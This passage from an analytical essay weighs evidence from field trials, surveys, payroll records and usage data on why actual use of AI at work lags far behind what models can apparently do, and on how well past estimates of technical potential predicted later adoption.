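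Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, combine parts of all three explanations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and the slower process of people and organisations adapting. They expect adaptation to take decades, as it did with electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned them around electric motors. Their view is closest to the slow adoption explanation, but they think much of the delay is sensible, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Like Patel, they doubt that a high test score means a model is reliable enough for real work.

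One objection to comparing AI with electricity is that using a chatbot doesn't require rewiring a building, and programmers took up AI within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a tool is very different from reorganising work around it. Most users spend little time using AI, which supports their reply.

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If people use the same models more | If a better model arrives and nothing else changes |
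|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Output rises | Little happens until people change their habits |
| Missing abilities | Output barely rises, and many people give up | Use and output rise quickly |
| Other steps limit output | Tasks get faster, but finished output rises much less | The same, unless the new model can do the slow steps |

The most informative studies therefore change how people use AI while keeping the models the same.

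### Trials that changed use and kept the models fixed

The best evidence for slow adoption comes from a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested whether firms struggle to discover where AI would be useful to them, which the paper calls the mapping problem. All the startups got access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general entrepreneurship workshops.

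The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour didn't change. Both groups had the same models, so gaps in the models' abilities can't explain the difference.

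But most of the extra revenue went to the most successful firms. Suppose 90 of 100 startups earn $10,000 each and the other ten earn $100,000 each. If those ten raise their revenue to $271,000 each and the rest gain nothing, average revenue is still 1.9 times as high. Some of the amounts in the trial were also small. One startup used AI to classify documents, check compliance and price bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks, with four customers. The case studies also covered business models, so some of the gain may have come from better ideas about what to sell. Startups have few old systems or approval rules, so an established insurer would probably gain less from the same advice.

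Access to AI advice did less for small businesses in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial that gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs a business assistant built on GPT-4 and found no clear average effect on their revenues and profits. The two trials can't be compared directly because they differ in many ways, including the models and the kinds of business. They are consistent with the idea that a firm needs to know where to use AI as well as have access to it, but the weaker result in Kenya could also mean that GPT-4's advice wasn't good enough.

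Telling workers that AI would save them time doesn't seem to be enough either. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations around the end of 2023. A random group was shown expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save on tasks in their jobs. These workers became more optimistic about the savings, and still were two weeks later, but they didn't use ChatGPT more than the others.

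Among workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it for that task within two weeks. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked the others why not, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted use. Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Of the financial advisers who expected large savings, 82% faced at least one of these obstacles, compared with 35% of software developers. These answers support the slow-adoption explanation, but they suggest that much of the delay comes from employers' rules, some of which protect confidential data for good reason. The time savings were also only the workers' estimates, and the need for training could partly be an excuse for not trying ChatGPT.

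Making people use AI more can reduce output. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 388 employees of a large US retailer, who all had the same AI tool. Employees required to use it in pairs, following a fixed procedure, produced far fewer and lower-quality documents than those who used it as they liked. Training that encouraged employees to treat the AI as a thought partner was associated with higher-quality individual work. Since the tool was the same, these differences came from how people worked with it. A firm that only requires more use might therefore gain little and wrongly blame the model.

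### A firm that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues have accepted. It paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

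It reached the target, but only in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the order went out. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

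AI's contribution is harder to measure because developers chose when to start using it. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that developers using AI at the April 2026 level produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without it. The rest of the 2.09-fold increase, a factor of about 1.43 (2.09 ÷ 1.46), occurred across all developers at the same time, mostly in early 2026. Better models, automated code review or something unrelated to AI could have caused some of it.

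This partly supports the slow-adoption explanation, because even a keen employer with an unlimited budget needed ten months. Cost was not a serious obstacle, with monthly spending on Claude Code reaching $856 per developer, or about $19 per pull request. But the models the developers used also changed. Anthropic released three major ones during the period, and the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose fastest after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users over non-users after any of the releases, but by then so few developers worked without AI that the comparison is weak.

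Code reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and people were checking less of the code. The reversal rate also doesn't capture code that works but will be hard to maintain.

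Starting to use AI also raised output more in newer code repositories. The gain was 44% in those created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This difference fits Scott's contrast between new prototypes and constrained products. It also fits Patel's argument, because work on old code often depends on knowledge that experienced staff have never written down. But the newer repositories also used more modern programming tools, so the age of the code may not be the cause.

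### More code, but few extra releases

A pull request is still several steps away from software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these steps. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

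| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review changes, combine them and decide when to publish. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is only 0.25. If both had equal weight and started at 1, output would be:

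*output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × human work^−3)^(−1/3)*

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. With the same amount of human work, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more. If code and human work both doubled, output would double.

If the company in He and colleagues' study followed the same pattern, twice as many pull requests would mean only about 20% to 25% more releases. But the number of releases can understate progress, since each could contain more improvements. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The total number of new apps across the four rose from mid-2025, but people didn't use new apps more in the first three months after launch in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. If people haven't found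 them, neither a better coding model nor faster reviewers would help much.

These results fit the third explanation best, though they don't rule out missing abilities. The effects on coding grew with each generation of tools and tracked major model launches. A model that people trusted to review code could also remove one of the bottlenecks. The comparison isn't a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on earlier activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

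### METR's developer trials

METR ran the best-known randomised trial of AI coding tools in early 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This was strong evidence at the time that the models lacked important abilities, because the developers had the tools and were still slower, but those models are now far out of date.

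In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results rules out zero time savings, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than it measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 80% of the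 time on three and 5% on the other seven. If the developer submits only those seven, the trial measures a saving of 5%, although the true average is 27.5%.

The change between the trials suggests that the models' missing abilities explained more of the gap in early 2025 than a year later. Practice could also have helped the returning developers, since METR didn't vary the models and the developers' experience separately. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they already want to use it wherever it helps, so slow adoption is unlikely to explain why they still do some tasks without it.

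Time saved on a task can still overstate what the person gains. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. But if they would never have built it by hand, AI hasn't saved them those days, and the dashboard may be only slightly useful. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in a separate survey how much more value they created with AI, instead of how much faster they worked.

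### Danish payroll records

The most detailed evidence on what happens to pay and working hours comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in the same 11 occupations as before, and linked their answers to monthly payroll records.

Employers made a large difference to chatbot use. Where they encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 28% did so daily. Where they did none of these, the figures were 41% and 7%. Workers whose employers encouraged use also reported larger benefits. Similar employers often chose different policies. Within occupations, a firm's age, size, productivity and other recorded traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether it encouraged use. If chatbots had simply been unable to do the work, employers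 of the same kinds of workers would probably have agreed more on whether to encourage them.

Pay and hours hardly changed. Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% where employers encouraged use and 4% where they didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes since then and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. They found no effect on earnings even among daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day. But chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, though chatbots may not have been the reason.

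An hour a day is an eighth of a normal working day, so one might expect a measurable effect. Workers may have overestimated the savings, or they may have saved the time without producing anything their employer would pay more for. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and AI also created some new tasks. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, 35% involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot at work now had to detect homework written by one.

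Employers could also have kept the gains. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether output or profits rose. Their results support slow adoption as an explanation for workers' uneven use of chatbots, but they don't show that more use would have raised output. The payroll data also end in December 2024, before coding agents and other systems that work alone had spread widely.

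### Which explanation fits best?

| Evidence | Did everyone have the same models? | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Startup trial by Kim, Kim and Koning | Yes | Slow adoption |
| Danish information trial | Yes | Slow adoption, caused more by rules and lack of training than by ignorance |
| Company studied by He and colleagues | No, they improved over time | Slow adoption, then a bottleneck in review |
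| GitHub data from Demirer and colleagues | No | Other steps limit output |
| METR's early 2025 trial | Yes, when AI was allowed | Missing abilities, in models now out of date |
| Danish payroll records | Broadly | Slow adoption for use, with no clear answer for output |

Slow adoption explains part of the gap. People with the same models used them very differently depending on what they knew and what their employers did, and in the startup trial the extra uses led to more revenue. But the software evidence suggests that closing the gap in use would add much less to output than the time savings imply, at least until firms reorganise the other steps. If so, most estimates of what unused capability is worth should be lower.

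Missing abilities explain why firms seldom give AI a whole job better than they explain why so many workers barely use it for drafting. Patel mainly addresses the first question, while Simo and Scott mainly address the second, so part of their disagreement comes from discussing different kinds of work.

### Why early adopters are a poor guide

The gains of firms that already use AI usually overstate what the remaining firms would gain, because the people and firms with most to gain have most reason to start. Suppose AI would save 20 firms 12% of their working time and another 80 firms 3%. If the 20 adopt first, a survey of users would show an average saving of 12%, but the average would be 4.8% if all 100 firms adopted.

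Early adopters also tend to be doing well already. At the company that set out to double its output, early adopters produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have attributed that lead to AI, just as it would have attributed Danish users' higher pay to chatbots. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it had large AI budgets, many new code repositories and strong pressure to adopt. They therefore treat its gains as an upper bound.

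Early results can also understate the benefits of AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, before firms had generative AI. Firms that adopted AI for industrial uses became less productive and less profitable at first, and gained only later. Older businesses had the largest losses. A survey in the first year might therefore have made AI look useless, while a later survey of the successful adopters would have missed how much older firms could lose first.

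A fairer test would assign help at random to people who have not yet taken up AI. Alfaro et al. (2026) have registered a similar trial in *Moving Laggards*, with about 10,000 employees of one of Europe's largest banks, who will get training, email nudges, both or neither. The researchers plan to look separately at staff who have access to AI but don't use it regularly for work. If those employees start using AI after training and keep using it, slow adoption would be the more likely reason they hadn't before. If they try it and stop, the models may lack something they need for their jobs.

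## How well have such estimates predicted what happened next?

A large gap between what AI could do and what people use it for might help predict where AI use will spread and how fast. Ratings of potential have predicted fairly well where it spreads, but they are almost no help in predicting how fast. Two well-known estimates of technical potential, one for offshoring and one for automation, misled people mostly when taken as timetables.

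### Where people use AI

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks in early 2023, before most people had used a chatbot at work, so later usage is a test of their ratings. Anthropic compared the ratings with four releases of Claude usage data and found that 97% of usage fell on tasks rated feasible, including 68% on tasks that a model could speed up without added software.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the share of all tasks in each category. GPT-4 rated about 55% of tasks as feasible when it applied the 2023 rubric, so if people had picked tasks at random, about 55% of usage would have fallen on feasible tasks.

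| 2023 rating | Share of all tasks | Share of Claude usage | Usage compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible for a model alone | 14% | 68% | 4.9 times |
| Feasible with added software or vision | 41% | 29% | 0.7 times |
| Not feasible | 45% | 3% | 0.07 times |

The 68% is therefore more impressive than the 97%. On average, a task in the top row had about 70 times as much usage as one in the bottom row.

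Part of this test is easy to pass, though. People type text into a chatbot, so its logs will contain little bricklaying whatever the ratings were. Usage is also skewed toward computing jobs, which account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of US employment, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026). If computing made up 32% of the usage in the table and all of it was in the top row, 53% of the remaining usage would still be in that row. If computing made up 52%, the figure would be 33%, still more than twice the 14% expected by chance.

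Surveys are a better test because they cover every AI product and include people who don't use any. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) compared several exposure measures with the share of workers in each of 141 occupations who reported using generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey. The 2023 ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with reported use, so they explained about 54% of the variation between occupations. Exposure to the machine learning that came before chatbots had almost no correlation with reported use (−0.01), which suggests that the match doesn't just reflect office workers liking new software.

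Microsoft's data show a similar result. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, scored occupations by how often and how successfully people used Bing Copilot for their kinds of work in 2024. These scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between the ratings and Anthropic's observed exposure, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic uses the same ratings to calculate observed exposure.

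Some other exposure scores do much worse. The measures that Bick and colleagues tested explained 5% to 53% of the variation for occupations and 7% to 44% for tasks. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks used it. People in jobs with a lot of autonomy used it more than predicted, possibly because they didn't need permission and could keep the benefits of working faster.

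None of these correlations tests whether the estimates are the right size. Suppose raters say that AI could speed up 20% of the work in one job and 60% in another, and people use it for 1% and 3%. The ratings get the ratio between the two jobs right, although use is only a twentieth of the estimated potential. The correlation would be the same if use were ten times as high in both jobs.

### Job projections and actual jobs

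Massenkoff and McCrory, who made the comparison with Claude usage for Anthropic, also compared observed exposure with official projections of US employment from 2024 to 2034. For every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's work that Claude usage covered, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. At that rate, computer programmers, with 75% coverage, would have 4.5 points less projected growth over the decade than an occupation with no coverage. The 2023 ratings alone had no such link to the projections.

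A projection is another estimate rather than an outcome, so this doesn't show that usage data predict job losses better than ratings do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the projections are not meant as forecasts, and that the bureau adjusts for new technology conservatively, where the evidence is convincing. Massenkoff and McCrory add that past projections were right about direction but predicted little beyond what extending existing trends would have.

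The projections are not fully independent of the ratings either. In a presentation on generative AI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said that its staff had used two sets of exposure scores, including the 2023 ratings, to identify occupations to study. The overlap has since grown, because the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combine five measures, including the 2023 ratings, observed exposure and the Copilot scores. The bureau warns that its categories do not forecast employment or the probability that employers will adopt AI.

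Some of the link between exposure and projected growth also reflects who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut divided each occupation's exposure score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. That ratio is about 9 for computing jobs and 0.08 for food preparation. After this correction, a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure was associated with a difference in projected growth of 0.38 percentage points, down from 0.70.

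Actual employment is a better test than projections, but the results so far are mixed. Dominski and colleagues compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. Occupations in which AI's potential had grown more did not lose a detectable number of workers overall, but their number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of growth in potential. Most of that decline came from office and customer service jobs, while the technical jobs in which AI had advanced the most contributed little. Dominski and colleagues didn't find this pattern for 2017 to 2022, but they don't claim that AI caused the decline. Frank and colleagues had found that the job market for exposed occupations began to weaken before ChatGPT came out.

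### Two earlier estimates of technical potential

In *How Many US Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2009), the economist Alan Blinder ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily people in other countries could do the work and deliver it as goods or electronically. He estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable or would become so within a decade or two.

A decade after Blinder estimated that a quarter of American jobs could be offshored, most of the jobs he had identified still had healthy employment growth, as Anthropic notes in its warning about the record of such predictions. This growth is consistent with his estimate, because he expressly did not try to predict how many jobs would move abroad, and employers can keep hiring at home for a job that is easy to offshore. But anyone who took the estimate to mean that a quarter of American jobs were about to leave was wrong.

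*The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated how susceptible US jobs were to automation. It circulated in 2013 and was published in a journal in 2017. Machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on O\*NET's job descriptions, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk, and they made up 47% of US employment.

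It is unclear whether Frey and Osborne meant their 2013 estimate, that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, as a forecast. They wrote that they were estimating what computers could potentially do, not predicting how many jobs employers would automate. But they also suggested that the high-risk jobs could be automated within perhaps a decade or two. Many readers remembered the 47% and the decade but forgot that the estimate was of what computers could potentially do.

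US employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections*. That rules out a future in which nearly half of all jobs disappeared within ten years and nothing replaced them. But total employment is a poor test of how the estimates ranked jobs by risk, because people whose jobs disappear can find work elsewhere. The OECD study *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) provides a more direct test, using a later measure of automation risk. Across 21 countries, employment in high-risk jobs still grew by 6% between 2012 and 2019, compared with 18% in low-risk jobs, so the risk scores gave some indication of where growth would be slower.

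The second decade of Frey and Osborne's forecast has not ended, and the technology has changed since they wrote. They rated low-paid, routine jobs as the most at risk, but Henseke and colleagues find the highest exposure to language models in professional and managerial work. A ranking can therefore go out of date when a different kind of AI arrives, even if it was right for the earlier technology.

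The newer studies include similar warnings. Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity or automation, because social, economic and regulatory factors also matter.

### Is the gap closing?

Earlier estimates are difficult to check against later usage data because the releases are hard to compare. Between December 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic published five sets of Claude data, covering models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. In the same period, it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, and changed its prices at least twice. Both changes probably brought in different users. Yin and Ogut ran the same employment analysis with the first and last of these sets, changing only the usage data. The estimated fall in employment per standard deviation of exposure rose from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points.

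The next release changed the method as well. Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling in June and added Cowork, a product for longer tasks. It also reported that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. If a team of writers moved from chat to Claude Code, their message count would fall by 92% for the same number of posts.

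Use of Copilot became more varied between January and September 2024. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the 20 most common kinds of work accounted for 75% of what users were trying to do in January, and that by September it took 28 kinds to reach that share. But they cite another analysis showing that individual users narrowed their range of tasks over the same period. The wider range therefore probably came from new users with different work, not from people finding more uses for AI in their own jobs.

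Potential has been growing too. Dominski and colleagues split O\*NET's tasks into about 99,000 subtasks and had three language models rate each one for several stages of AI. A task's score averages three percentages: the time AI could save, the share of the task it could complete alone, and the share in which people have no particular advantage. The share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8% for the first chatbots to 41% for agents.

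With some rough assumptions, these scores can show which way the gap has moved. The average occupation scored 36 for the reasoning models of early 2025 and 45 for the agents of early 2026. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31% in November 2024 to 45% in May 2026, while the average user's hours of use changed little. The table assumes that each user spends 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week using generative AI, the average that executives reported.

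| | Around early 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential (average score out of 100) | 36 | 45 |
| Use (share of working time) | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Potential minus use | About 35 | About 43 |
| Use divided by potential | 3.2% | 3.8% |

On these numbers, the gap between potential and actual use widened, even though use grew faster in percentage terms. Whether people appear to be catching up or falling behind therefore depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. Assuming five hours of use a week instead of 1.5 changes the amounts but not the direction of either measure.

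The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the amounts, because the score doesn't measure a share of working time and hours of active use leave out much of what agents do. The raters also judged the older models in hindsight, and they disagreed most about how much agents had added. If agents had added nothing, the gap would have narrowed slightly.

In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic began in April 2026, nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work tasks in a year. Respondents also thought AI could already do more of their work than observed exposure suggests, though they were heavier users than most.

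### Fixing the tasks

For a cleaner test, researchers would list the tasks that models could do in a given year and track how much people use AI for those tasks in later years. They would keep a separate list of tasks that become feasible afterwards.

Suppose AI could help with 100 hours of a firm's work in the first year, and staff use it for 20 of them. A better model could then help with another 60 hours.

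| | Feasible hours | Hours with AI | Unused hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Second year, original tasks | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Second year, newly feasible tasks | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Second year, total | 160 | 40 | 120 |

The total gap grew by half, from 80 hours to 120, but the gap on the original tasks fell by almost a fifth. Only the second figure reflects how quickly people take up existing capabilities.

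Anthropic's published comparison comes close to this test because it uses the same 2023 ratings to measure potential as the usage data change. But some of those ratings were based on software that nobody had built in 2023, so AI capability was not yet available for every task on the original list. A better list would contain tasks on which a released model had passed a graded test.

Bick and colleagues have surveyed AI use activity by activity since August 2025, and their data could be used to test such estimates. The ranking of activities by AI use was fairly stable over the first four rounds, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 between rounds. Each round reaches only about 5,000 people, so researchers would have to group similar activities to detect smaller changes.

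Better models would still complicate the result. A lawyer might try AI for summarising contracts in 2025, find too many mistakes, and take it up again in 2027 with a better model. The task was on the 2025 list, but the old model did not cause the change. Researchers could partly separate the effect of better models from the delayed use of existing ones by studying organisations that kept the same model throughout, such as a hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines.

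### Equal gaps can close at different speeds

Bick and colleagues use a simple model of why people take up AI for one task and not for another:

*share of workers who use AI for a task = share whose cost of adopting it is below the gain*

Some obstacles to using AI affect everyone doing a task, such as confidential data, and others depend on the worker, such as a lack of practice. An exposure rating estimates only the gain from using AI and leaves out these obstacles. Two tasks with the same rating can therefore have very different levels of use, and the gap between possible and actual use can close much faster for one than for the other, depending on how quickly the obstacles shrink.

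Suppose a law firm and a hospital each have 1,000 hours of work a month that AI could help with and doesn't. The law firm needs only subscriptions, and each month its staff begin to use AI for a tenth of the hours that remain. The hospital must first replace its records system, which takes two years, and then proceeds at the same rate. After any delay is over:

*unused hours = 1,000 × 0.9^(months since people could start)*

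| | Now | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 1,000 | 282 | 23 |
| Hospital | 1,000 | 1,000 | 282 |

Any method of measuring the two gaps today would give the same number for both. The office worker's 5.5 unused hours include both kinds.

Factories went through both kinds of change when they adopted electricity. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another 20 years to supply more than half. An owner could replace the steam engine with one large motor fairly quickly and keep the old shafts and belts. Giving each machine its own motor brought larger benefits but often required a new layout or a new building. An engineer in 1900 could have estimated quite accurately how much machinery electricity could drive and still have been wrong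 by decades about when it would do so.

The slower changes may again be worth more. In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. If this is true of other companies, the unused hours could shrink quickly at first while most of the unused value remained.

Tasks can also move from the slow group to the fast one. In a British survey from 2023 and 2024, Henseke and colleagues found that workers' reported AI use matched the tasks a model could do alone more closely than tasks that needed added software. This held with the scores from eight of their nine raters. In the American data from 2025 and 2026, however, the version of the 2023 ratings that fully counts software-dependent tasks predicts use well. The comparison is only suggestive because the surveys and ratings differ.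 But by then, many tasks that had once needed a separate product needed only a chatbot subscription.

Use may also grow faster as people gain experience. Bick and colleagues found that workers whose jobs include tasks AI is commonly used for were more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that people make the effort to learn AI once, for a task where the benefit is obvious, and then try it on others. If so, the law firm's steady rate of 10% a month would be too high for the first few months and too low for the middle ones.
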